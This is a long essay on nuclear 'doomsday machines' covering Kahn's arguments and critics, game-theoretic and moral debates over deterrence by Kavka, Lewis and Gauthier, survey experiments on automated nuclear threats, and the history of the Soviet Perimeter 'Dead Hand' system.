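Kahn thought his third device was the one people might really adopt. The Homicide Pact Machine, which he called the Suicide Pact Machine in the essay, would make any failure of Type I Deterrence mean automatic death for both sides. Each country would stand ready to destroy the other. Neither would "cheat" by buying effective defences for its own society, such as fallout shelters, or forces able to destroy the enemy's weapons before they were fired.

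Kahn granted that the pact was better than a Doomsday Machine for humanitarians and neutral countries, since it wasn't meant to kill the whole world. But for the two countries in it, the pact had many of the same faults in a milder form. It still made destruction automatic and left no way to limit the damage if deterrence failed.

The pact's chief advantage was psychological. A country with a Doomsday Machine would be killed by its own equipment, which Kahn called a "bizarre situation", whereas under the pact the enemy would do the killing. Intellectuals might see no difference, but Kahn said that policy makers and practical men preferred to be killed by the other side. In the passage that Air Force Magazine reprints, he added that this view was dangerous because it "no longer strikes some people as bizarre".

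Kahn considered the Homicide Pact the greater danger because somebody might choose it, even though it would kill fewer people than a Doomsday Machine. Every official would reject a plan for a Doomsday Machine, but they could approve the pact because it had begun to look like common sense. Kahn wrote that NATO had already followed such a policy, though only half intentionally, and that the United States had recently come extremely close to adopting it officially.

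He also doubted that the Soviet Union would keep its side of the bargain. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced cuts to Soviet conventional forces and spoke in terms that resembled Western ideas of deterrence. But Kahn saw no sign that the Soviets had stopped seeking the ability to fight and survive a nuclear war, which would leave only the American population as a hostage. He suspected that the cuts might be meant to help them gain that ability.

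Even if both sides complied, the pact would not help with Type II Deterrence. The Harvard Crimson's February 1961 review of the book retells one of Kahn's scenarios, in which the Soviets announce that they will take over Western Europe, one country a month. Limited American resistance would devastate whichever country it was meant to save, and an all-out strike would bring retaliation against American cities. The American president has plenty of time to think, and the longer he does, the more sensible it seems to give in. Kahn compared a country in this position to one that had signed a nonaggression treaty with the Soviets and handed over almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it.

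A government might try to make its threat more credible by making it look more automatic, but that would frighten its allies. Kahn argued that America's allies would find a credible threat of general war too dangerous to live with, and would not feel protected by one that wasn't credible. He wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world". He also thought that a threat of mutual suicide was too uninspiring to sustain a policy for long, and that it would be "totally immoral" if it explicitly involved annihilating all humanity.

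### Kahn's alternative and its critics

Kahn wanted the United States to be able to fight a nuclear war, limit the damage and recover. That required shelters and plans to evacuate cities, retaliatory forces that could survive a first strike, and conventional forces for smaller conflicts. It also required a credible ability to strike first. If the Soviets invaded Western Europe, the United States could evacuate its cities, put its forces on high alert and issue an ultimatum. The Soviets could then attack, wait or back down. Kahn hoped they would back down but admitted they might not.

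He supported this by claiming that many people could survive a nuclear war and rebuild. The book includes a table of "tragic but distinguishable" postwar states, starting at two million dead. Kahn wrote that with enough preparation, war "would not preclude normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors". He suggested building factories underground and sheltering New Yorkers in caverns.

James Newman, reviewing the book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder". In *Closed System*, published in the *New Left Review*, Shuttleworth joked that enough civil defence would make nuclear war survivable, since casualties would be very low if everyone first moved to the moon. Kahn's conclusion did depend on how much protection a government could really provide. Ghamari-Tabrizi, the biographer whose book Levin reviewed, also finds the civil defence plans far-fetched and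 thinks it was "folly to downplay the scientific uncertainties" about life after a war. Kahn's estimates couldn't include the cooling effect of soot from burning cities, which scientists did not seriously study until the 1980s.

Other critics worried less about whether Kahn was right than about what would happen if people believed him. One of them reviewed Kahn's *On Escalation* in the *New York Review of Books* in July 1965. The book arranges conflicts on a ladder of 44 rungs, from ordinary Cold War friction to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything. The Cuban missile crisis is only at rung 9, and limited use of nuclear weapons begins around rung 21. The reviewer argued that Kahn was taking the mystery out of nuclear war, and that for most people its unthinkability was "the only guarantee of its improbability". If leaders came to believe that a nuclear war could be kept small,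 they might start one and then fail to contain it.

Kahn sympathised with this fear and accepted that both sides were more likely to try nuclear bargaining the more they believed in it. But he thought that governments would run these risks anyway and should understand them first. The reviewer called this "not such a bad" answer. It is a good answer to anyone who wants strategists to stay silent, but a weaker defence of Kahn's particular advice, because a government can study limited nuclear war and conclude that it should never try to fight one.

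A gentler critic, William Lee Miller, called the book amoral rather than immoral and thought people should approach the subject with some awe. In a published reply, *On Thermonuclear War* (1961), Kahn compared his book to a treatise on cancer surgery. Nobody expects such a treatise to keep repeating that suffering is bad, or thinks readers will become indifferent to pain if it doesn't. Awe, he wrote, was the worst frame of mind for research. The comparison answers the charge of callousness. But because a surgeon's confidence doesn't cause cancer, the comparison doesn't address other critics' worry that a government confident of surviving a war might be readier to risk one.

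Kahn's own account of accidental war gives the critics some support. He warned that one side might take a defensive precaution during a scare, that the other might mistake it for preparation to attack and respond in kind, and that each response would seem to confirm the other's fears. Evacuating American cities before an ultimatum would very easily be taken for preparation to attack, and the other side would hardly be mistaken, since the purpose would be to make an American first strike believable.

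Kahn's defenders reply that his critics have mistaken a warning for a recommendation. An editor's note in Air Force Magazine says that nobody opposed Doomsday Machine-like thinking more than Kahn. Levin points out that Kahn freely admitted the "chilling uncertainties" in his estimates and said that no policymaker could comfortably go to war based on them. Levin adds that Kahn opposed small battlefield nuclear weapons because they would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, and was an early advocate of pledging never to use nuclear weapons first.

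Kahn's defenders are clearly right about the Doomsday Machine. The no-first-use pledge is harder to reconcile with what he wrote in 1960, because his answer to an invasion of Western Europe relied on a credible threat to strike the Soviet Union first. A reader can accept all of his objections to the machine and still reject his confidence in shelters, since none of those objections depends on a nuclear war being survivable.

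The writer Norman Podhoretz said he would recommend Kahn's works far sooner than those of the nuclear pacifists to convince a sceptic that there was no security in the balance of terror. *On Herman Kahn* (Reason, 2005), which quotes the remark, responds that the balance of terror "finally did work".

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but that does not show that the risk was acceptably low. In 1960 Kahn put the chance of accidental war at no more than about 1 in 10 a year, and said that even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory because the situation could not go on indefinitely. At 1 in 10 a year, the chance of getting from 1960 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 without such a war would have been about 4 per cent, so the outcome is strong evidence against a risk that high. At 1 in 100 it would have been about 73 per cent, so the world would probably have avoided accidental war even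 at a level of risk that Kahn called unsatisfactory.

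## Can a threat to kill everyone, oneself included, be rational?

If an enemy attacks despite a threat of retaliation, the threat has failed, and carrying it out can't bring back the dead. It will only kill millions more people, most of whom had no say in the attack. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny argues that retaliation at that point would not even be rational. He also sees little moral difference between the side that struck first and the side that struck back.

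An enemy who expects the victim to act sensibly will expect no retaliation, so the threat won't deter them. This credibility problem is worst for a threat to kill everyone. A country that has lost half its cities might still fire ordinary missiles at the enemy's remaining weapons in the hope of saving the other half. It would have no such reason to set off a doomsday machine, which would kill the people it still hoped to protect.

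Szilard thought such a threat could work as long as the enemy couldn't be sure it was empty. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, gives a rough idea of how much doubt is enough.

### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table gives one driver's score for each outcome. The numbers are invented, but the outcomes rank in the same order in any game of chicken.

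| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | +1 | −100 |

If the chance that the other driver will go straight is *p*, swerving scores −*p* on average and going straight scores (1 − *p*) − 100*p*. Swerving is better whenever *p* is more than 1 in 100, so a driver who is 98 per cent sure that the other is bluffing still does better to swerve. If a crash scored −1,000 instead of −100, swerving would be better whenever *p* was more than 1 in 1,000.

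So Szilard was right that a terrible threat doesn't have to be very believable to work. But the driver making the threat has just as much reason to swerve as the other driver, who knows this.

One driver can break the deadlock by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in plain view. The other driver now knows that *p* is 1 and has to swerve. Commitment means giving up the freedom to back down so that others believe a threat. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) apply the economist Thomas Schelling's image to nuclear weapons. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer has thrown away the wheel, because the computer will follow its program even when retaliation has become pointless.

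But if both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they are certain to crash. Kahn's imaginary superpowers got into this position when each programmed a machine to punish the other for building one.

Ordinary nuclear retaliation already threatens an attacker's leaders with their own deaths and the destruction of their country. Threatening to kill the rest of humanity as well adds little deterrence, unless those leaders care a great deal about other countries. A doomsday machine deters better mainly because its response is more certain, and a government could get much of that certainty by connecting an automatic trigger to ordinary missiles. The machine's remaining advantage is that, unlike missiles, it can't be intercepted. Its supporters would have to show that this advantage was worth the lives of everyone in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

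### Leaving something to chance

Schelling had another answer to the credibility problem, which didn't require anyone to give up control completely. An earlier version of *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. One wants something from the other and threatens to jump. The threat is hard to believe, because both would die. But the climber can walk closer to the edge, where either of them might slip. The companion then only has to believe that the climber is willing to risk dying.

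Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government does something similar when it puts its nuclear forces on high alert during a crisis. It may not intend to start a nuclear war, but the alert makes an accident or a misunderstanding more likely, and the other side may give way to end the danger.

A threat that creates a risk of war can be made larger or smaller. A government might accept a 1 per cent risk of war over an ally's territory even if it would never deliberately start a war over it. If the crisis gets too dangerous, either side can back down. A doomsday machine allows no such adjustment, because it kills everyone once someone triggers it.

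But Schelling's threats work only if the danger is real, and the danger grows with each crisis. If governments ran a 1 per cent risk of war in each of 50 crises, the chance of at least one war would be about 40 per cent. How much governments would gain by taking these risks is also unclear. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who used statistics and case histories and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. And unless a mechanical failure starts the war, somebody still has to decide to launch. An opponent who doubts that anyone would make that decision may be willing to take the same risk.

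### A secret machine

Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has already switched on its machine but is waiting until the following Monday to announce it. The American commander sends his bombers without knowing that the machine exists. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, explains that deterrence means producing fear "in the mind of the enemy", which a secret machine can't do. The machine can still be triggered, so it adds danger without deterring an attack.

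In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka points out that deterrence in general depends only on what the potential wrongdoer believes. It follows, in a reversal of Strangelove's complaint, that a fake machine everyone believed in would deter as well as a real one. The fake could never end the world by mistake, so a government that wanted both deterrence and survival would prefer it.

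Its enemies can work this out too, so they have reason to doubt any announcement. Schwartz and Horowitz raise this difficulty in their August 2026 article. Political leaders dislike giving up control, so a claim that they have handed nuclear weapons to a computer looks suspicious. They are also very unlikely to prove it by sharing the program, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz think an automated threat could still work, because the other side only has to think there is a reasonable chance that it is true. This fits the arithmetic of chicken, where a small chance of a very bad crash is enough to deter. It also means that a government could get some of the benefit by bluffing.

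### Do automated threats work better?

No government has openly threatened another with an automatic nuclear launch system, so there is no historical record to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three preregistered survey experiments in Britain, recording their predictions before collecting the data.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British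 and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

The researchers then measured how credible the threat was by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also asked whether Britain should join in crossing it, and counted a threat as more effective if it made people less willing to support joining.

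| Sample | Was the automated threat more credible? | Was it more effective? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | Not significantly (39.1% against 38.5%) | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. The automated-threat group also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia and more supportive of military spending, but it had no significant effect on either. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat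 worried people so much that automation couldn't add much.

The first study had explicitly told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the second study because a real system might well let a human override it. This made the two versions more alike, and the effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

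The MPs read both versions, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups. They thought a Russian nuclear launch was almost equally likely whether Putin or a computer was in charge, but they were less willing to cross the line when it was a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, since nobody can bargain with it, and so were more cautious. Or they may have thought voters would forgive them for backing down when facing something so unprecedented. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

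Automation also mattered less to the MPs than whether Putin mentioned nuclear weapons. The earlier version of the paper includes a third scenario, in which Putin gives only a vague warning. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, a human-controlled nuclear threat moved the MPs by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning. Automating the threat moved them by another 0.18 points.

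In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the results more strongly, writing that "automation made Russia's threats more credible and effective". They support this with the public's figure for credibility and the MPs' figure for effectiveness, but only the first public sample showed both effects clearly. Later in the article, they acknowledge that the results were inconsistent and that MPs didn't, on average, find automated threats more credible. They also call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest".

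A survey about an imaginary crisis can't show what a government would do in a real one. An MP risks nothing by answering a survey, and very few of the 117 would ever be present when a prime minister made the decision. The scenario also removed the hardest part of making an automated threat by stating that the system existed and was on. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might disagree about whether either was true.

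The experiment is even further from a doomsday machine. In its scenario, Putin threatened to launch "at least one" weapon to keep territory he had just conquered, whereas the owner of a doomsday machine threatens to kill everyone in response to an attack. The results partly support the idea that people treat a computer's threat differently from a leader's, but they can't show that anyone would believe a threat to end the world.

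### Is it right to intend something wrong?

Even if a threat would work, it might be wrong to make it. Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening retaliation. It can't bluff, because its enemy would probably find out through spies or leaks. It also knows that if the attack came, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka added to the scenario ash and dust that would block out the sun.

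Kavka called this a *special deterrent situation* and defined it by four conditions:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the act takes place.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the act.
3. Both the act and the retaliation would do a very large amount of harm, and the retaliation would do roughly as much as the act or less.
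4. If the act took place anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The fourth condition implies that retaliating would be wrong. But Kavka argued that forming the intention to retaliate would be right, because it would very probably prevent a catastrophe and carry only a small risk of causing one. He assumed that when great harm and injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this involves no more than a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He concluded that it can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out.

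This contradicts what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious, since someone who plans a murder and gives up only because the victim dies of a heart attack is about as bad as a murderer. Kavka replied that an intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what other people do and, if it works, is never carried out.

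Kavka then concluded that a good and rational person couldn't form the intention to retaliate, because such a person knows there will be conclusive reasons not to and can't sincerely plan to ignore them. To protect the country, good people would have to make themselves worse, by becoming willing to take revenge on the innocent. Kavka noted that strategists had already thought of using someone known to be vengeful, or a machine programmed to retaliate, as a substitute.

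An automatic machine therefore gives good people a way out of the paradox. They don't have to become willing to commit mass murder, because nobody will have to decide whether to retaliate. But they still have to decide whether to switch the machine on, knowing what it will do if deterrence fails.

But Kavka's argument doesn't justify switching on a doomsday machine. His third condition requires the retaliation to be no more than roughly as harmful as the attack, and a machine that kills everyone would fail this condition unless the attack was going to kill everyone anyway. If the retaliation is many times worse than the attack, a strong chance of preventing the attack isn't enough to make the threat right. Whether the threat is right then depends on exactly how small the chance of failure is.

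Many people, including Kenny, reject Kavka's conclusion because they accept the Wrongful Intentions Principle. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan describes the argument from this principle as probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He thinks it fails, but believes there are other strong arguments against deterrence.

The philosopher David Lewis (1984) raised a different objection in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*. He agreed with Kavka that it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, but thought real nuclear deterrence was nothing like this. After a nuclear attack, a president wouldn't know how many people were alive, how many weapons the enemy had left, or whether the war could still be stopped. A counterattack might be useless revenge or the only way to save the country. So the president could have the intention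 of retaliating only if it seemed right at the time. Lewis thought this intention alone would provide "deterrence galore", since even a limited nuclear counterattack would be dreadful. He thought a more ruthless intention would create needless danger.

Lewis's argument is a good defence of officers who would retaliate only in the hope of saving something. It doesn't defend the owner of a doomsday machine, who would know, without any information about the attack, that setting off the machine couldn't save anyone. If Lewis was also right that ordinary retaliation is frightening enough, the machine is unnecessary.

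### Gauthier's defence, and his retreat from it

Kavka was mainly concerned with morality. In 1984, David Gauthier argued that retaliation could be rational in the narrower sense of serving the retaliator's own aims. He reasoned that if intending to retaliate is the best way to prevent an attack, it is rational to form that intention, and therefore rational to carry it out, even though the attack has already happened and retaliation will only make things worse.

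Gauthier's reason was that someone who considers only future consequences when deciding what to do can't make believable commitments, and so misses out on their benefits. He illustrated this with a puzzle of Kavka's. A rich scholar will give you a million dollars at midnight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, but the scholar is very good at detecting insincerity. Kavka thought a rational person couldn't form the intention, because by morning there would be no reason to drink. Gauthier thought a rational person would form it, get the money and then drink the toxin.

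Lewis objected that Gauthier had treated two decisions as one. "To form an intention today is one thing," he wrote. "To retaliate tomorrow is something else." It may be rational to form the intention and irrational to carry it out, without contradiction, because these are different acts. Parfit (2001) makes a similar point about character. It could be in people's interests to have a disposition, and rational for them to acquire it, but still irrational to act on it.

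I think the objection succeeds against retaliation, and ten years later Gauthier largely gave up his defence for reasons of his own.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, compares threats with assurances. Suppose a farmer gets a neighbour's help with the harvest by sincerely promising to help in return. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would be better off breaking the promise. But keeping it still leaves the farmer better off than making no promise and harvesting alone. Gauthier therefore considers it rational to keep the promise.

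By contrast, someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it has failed, and doing so makes things worse than if they had never made it. Carrying out a threat is therefore normally irrational by Gauthier's new test. He conceded that if his new account was correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken.

Gauthier allowed an exception for general policies. A firm that always punishes competitors for cutting prices may lose money on one occasion but still gain from the policy overall, so it can be rational to go through with the punishment. But he ruled out what he called an "apocalyptic threat", which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. The harm from carrying it out once would outweigh everything the policy had ever gained. A threat to kill everyone, oneself included, clearly fits this description.

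Gauthier imagined strapping the person in the toxin puzzle to a couch overnight, with a tube and a timer to deliver the toxin in the morning. If that was the only way to convince the scholar, it would be rational to accept it. An automatic doomsday machine is similar. Its owner needs to show only that installing it was rational, not that ending the world would be rational once deterrence had failed. Whether it was rational to install depends on how much the machine reduces the chance of an attack and how many more people would die if it fired.

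### Counting expected deaths

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a country without a doomsday machine faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear attack, and that the resulting war would kill 500 million people. Multiplying the two gives 5 million expected deaths a year. The country then installs a machine, which cuts the chance of an attack to 0.1 per cent a year but ensures that any attack kills all 8 billion people. That gives 8 million expected deaths a year, an increase of 60 per cent, even if the machine never fires by mistake.

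To break even, the yearly chance of the machine firing would have to be 5 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.0625 per cent. This is a sixteenth of the original 1 per cent, close to the one-fifteenth that follows from Kahn's figures. The machine does better than break even only if the yearly chances of an attack and an error add up to less than 0.0625 per cent, or one firing in 1,600 years on average. If it cut the chance of an attack to 0.05 per cent, the limit for false triggers would be about one in 8,000 years. The limit on firings would be lower for anyone who also counted the people who would never be born.

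The result is very different for a government that counts only its own citizens. Suppose the country has 300 million people, 200 million of whom would die in the original war. Without the machine, it expects to lose 2 million citizens a year. With the machine, and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an attack, it expects to lose 300,000. By this standard, the machine is worth building unless the yearly chance of its firing exceeds about 0.67 per cent, more than ten times the limit for the world as a whole. A government could therefore have a rational case for building a machine that would leave everyone else much worse off.

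As with the Cold War, a long quiet spell would not show that the risk was acceptably low. In this example, a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of firing is too high, but a machine with that risk would still have a 92 per cent chance of getting through 80 years without firing. At the break-even level, the chance would be 95 per cent. The machine's owners would have to rely on engineers' estimates of how often the sensors and computers might fail, and on guesses about how often an enemy would have attacked without the machine.

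## Has anyone built an automatic retaliation system?

There is no public evidence that any government has let a machine make the whole decision to retaliate. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, which Russia still operates. Soviet planners feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill the country's leaders and cut their links to the missile forces. Many missiles might survive in hardened silos but never receive an order to fire, so the Soviets built Perimeter to deliver one.

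Work on the system began in the 1970s, and it went on duty in January 1985. Its most unusual parts are missiles that carry radio equipment instead of a warhead. In flight, they would broadcast a coded order that would launch the surviving missiles, as Khodorkovsky (2026) explains in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* The United States had rockets for the same purpose from the 1960s until 1991.

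People use "Dead Hand" to mean either Perimeter or the whole Soviet procedure for retaliating after the leaders are dead. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, prefers the second meaning. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026), he describes Perimeter as only one of many channels for sending the order to retaliate.

### From warning to launch

Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the procedure. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If satellites or radars reported an attack, duty officers would assess the alarm and set up a conference call, probably between the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If these leaders agreed, they would send a *preliminary command*, which made it possible to transmit a launch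 order later but did not itself launch anything.

The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then the leaders could decide not to retaliate, for example if a single missile seemed to have been fired by accident.

If the leaders were dead, a reserve command post could give the order. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three conditions: the post had lost contact with the supreme commander, sensors had recorded nuclear explosions inside the country, and the supreme commander had authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand, most probably along with the preliminary command.

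| Step | Who or what acts |
|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Satellites, radars and computers, with officers checking the result |
| Preliminary command | The political and military leaders |
| Proof of an attack | Sensors that detect nuclear explosions |
| Launch order | The leaders, or a reserve command post if they are lost |
| Transmission of the order | Perimeter's rockets and other channels |
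| Launch of surviving silo missiles | The missiles' own equipment, if the order comes through Perimeter |

Machines therefore handle the start and end of the procedure, and people handle the middle. Podvig says no outsider knows how free the officers at a reserve post would have been to refuse.

Much of the rest is also uncertain. The 2001 chapter says there is "almost no information" in public about Russian nuclear command, and it relies heavily on a few well-informed people. It also lists launch on warning as a main Soviet option. By 2025, however, Podvig had concluded that Soviet planners had considered and rejected it, partly because their radars would detect incoming missiles too late. One of his informants, the missile official Gennady Khromov, told him that designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. Outsiders cannot check whether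 they met that goal.

### The automatic mode

Perimeter's designers considered taking people out of the last step. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander could have switched the system on at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The designers gave up this plan because of the danger that nobody could stop the process once it had started.

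The idea came back in 1985, when Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Top commanders would have activated the system in a crisis. Podvig (2006), who published the document in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, notes that Belyakov added "with a notification to the adversary" in brackets. Like Dr. Strangelove, Belyakov saw that the system couldn't deter an adversary who didn't know about it.

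Belyakov is unlikely to have complained that the proposal was neglected if the Soviet Union had already been running its system that way. The document is therefore good evidence about the period up to 1985, but it is not evidence about later decisions. Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated in the automatic mode.

The recollections of Soviet officials are harder to reconcile. BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed several of them in the early 1990s:

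- Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that a system existed which would launch all the missiles automatically once someone activated it in a crisis.
- Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff, said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous.
- Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser, said that the Dead Hand was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic.
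- Viktor Surikov, of a missile research institute, said that designers had produced an automatic system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the system he described as real. Katayev's date is also from before Perimeter entered service. Belyakov's complaint deserves more weight than any of these memories because he wrote it at the time, for colleagues who knew the facts.

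The interviews are more useful on Soviet motives. BDM's analysts concluded that American intelligence had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the Soviet leadership "was deterred from using nuclear weapons", according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

### A reason to wait

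Some of the people who worked on Perimeter thought it made nuclear war less likely. A leader who sees a warning may have only minutes to act, since long-range missiles arrive within 15 to 30 minutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls launching on such a warning the riskiest scenario, because a malfunction or a provocation could cause a global catastrophe.

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command, said in interviews for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) that Perimeter existed "to avoid a tragic mistake". He argued that if radar picked up an ambiguous signal, the leaders could switch the system on and wait. It would stand down if the signal turned out to be geese, but if it was an attack, retaliation would follow even if the leaders died.

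Kahn's machine had almost the opposite purpose, which was to frighten an enemy. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders without the Americans knowing it existed, but it could not discourage a decapitation strike while it was secret. The system became public knowledge only after the Cold War, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it using information from Yarynich. In 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand on social media, and Donald Trump responded that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

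Yarynich was defending a system he knew from the inside, and there is no record of it calming a Soviet leader in a crisis. If Podvig is right about launch on warning, Soviet plans already gave leaders a reason to wait. But those plans depended on getting orders through after an attack, which was Perimeter's purpose. Yarynich's argument is plausible, as long as the leaders trusted the system and an officer still checked the evidence before giving the order.

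### The bunker in the Urals

In September 2026 the Danish news organisation Danwatch and Britain's *Sunday Times* reported that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. They had investigated jointly with the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group that Khodorkovsky founded in exile, but Podvig notes that the Dossier Center's own story avoided describing the system as reactivated. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian military procurement documents collected from a public database. They show that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers for Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals.

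The investigators also found articles by retired officers, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Major General Viktor Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental duty at the site. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full duty two years earlier.

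Two experts quoted in *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (Esina, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, disagreed about the reason for the work. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, thought that Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy, mentioned the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Those strikes took place in 2025, after the purchases in the documents, so they can't explain why the work began.

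Podvig rejected the word "reactivated", telling The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated." He pointed to a poster the Dossier Center had found that gives a chronology of the military unit at the site. According to the poster, construction began in 1982 and is still under way. Podvig accepts that Russia has completed a significant upgrade, but he sees no sign that the basic principles of its command system have changed. He also considers it normal for a nuclear power to want a command post that can survive an attack.

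Podvig has the better case on reactivation, because purchases of steel and cable are evidence of construction but not of a change in purpose. Khalin's statement about automation is more troubling. He helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. In a newspaper for missile veterans, he wrote that Russia's leaders could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. An officer makes the final decision in the automated mode, while the automatic mode, once the leaders have switched it on, sends the launch order when the programmed conditions are met.

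Podvig replied that this capability was not new and had existed in the 1980s. But in 2006 he had written that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. The two statements are consistent if the wider command system could have run automatically but never did. In that case, a policy keeps an officer in the sequence, and Russia's leaders could change that policy without anyone outside noticing. Khalin described what the equipment can do but did not say that Russia operates it in the automatic mode, and no published document shows that it does.

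Podvig doubts that it matters much, at this point in the sequence, whether an officer inside a mountain turns a key because a red light has come on or the signal behind the light turns the key directly. If the officer always obeys the light, the result is the same.

An incident from the mid-1970s suggests that officers don't always obey. A technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the rocket forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one followed it, and the others recognised the mistake. But this was a peacetime order to raise readiness, and the officers had good reason to think it was wrong. After nuclear explosions and silence from Moscow, an officer would have far less reason to doubt the red light, so the human check at a reserve post is weaker than it sounds, though probably still worth keeping.

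### Judging a warning

Podvig worries more about automation at the start of the sequence, when people decide whether a warning is real. An error there could lead Russian leaders to send the preliminary command. In the United States, where the command system relies more on early warning, an error could contribute directly to a decision to launch.

The best-known example is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. A computer processing satellite data reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, found no visual confirmation and reported that the alarm was false. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says he may have prevented an all-out nuclear war.

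Petrov used information that the computer didn't have. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. A commission later reportedly found that the system's software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

Several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm after Petrov, so he was not the last barrier before a war, despite the popular version of the story. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering acting on the alarm. Even if everyone above Petrov had believed it, they would probably have done no more than send the preliminary command. Soviet forces would still have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. Podvig therefore thinks accounts of the incident somewhat exaggerate the danger, although Petrov made the right call and could not have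 known what his superiors would do.

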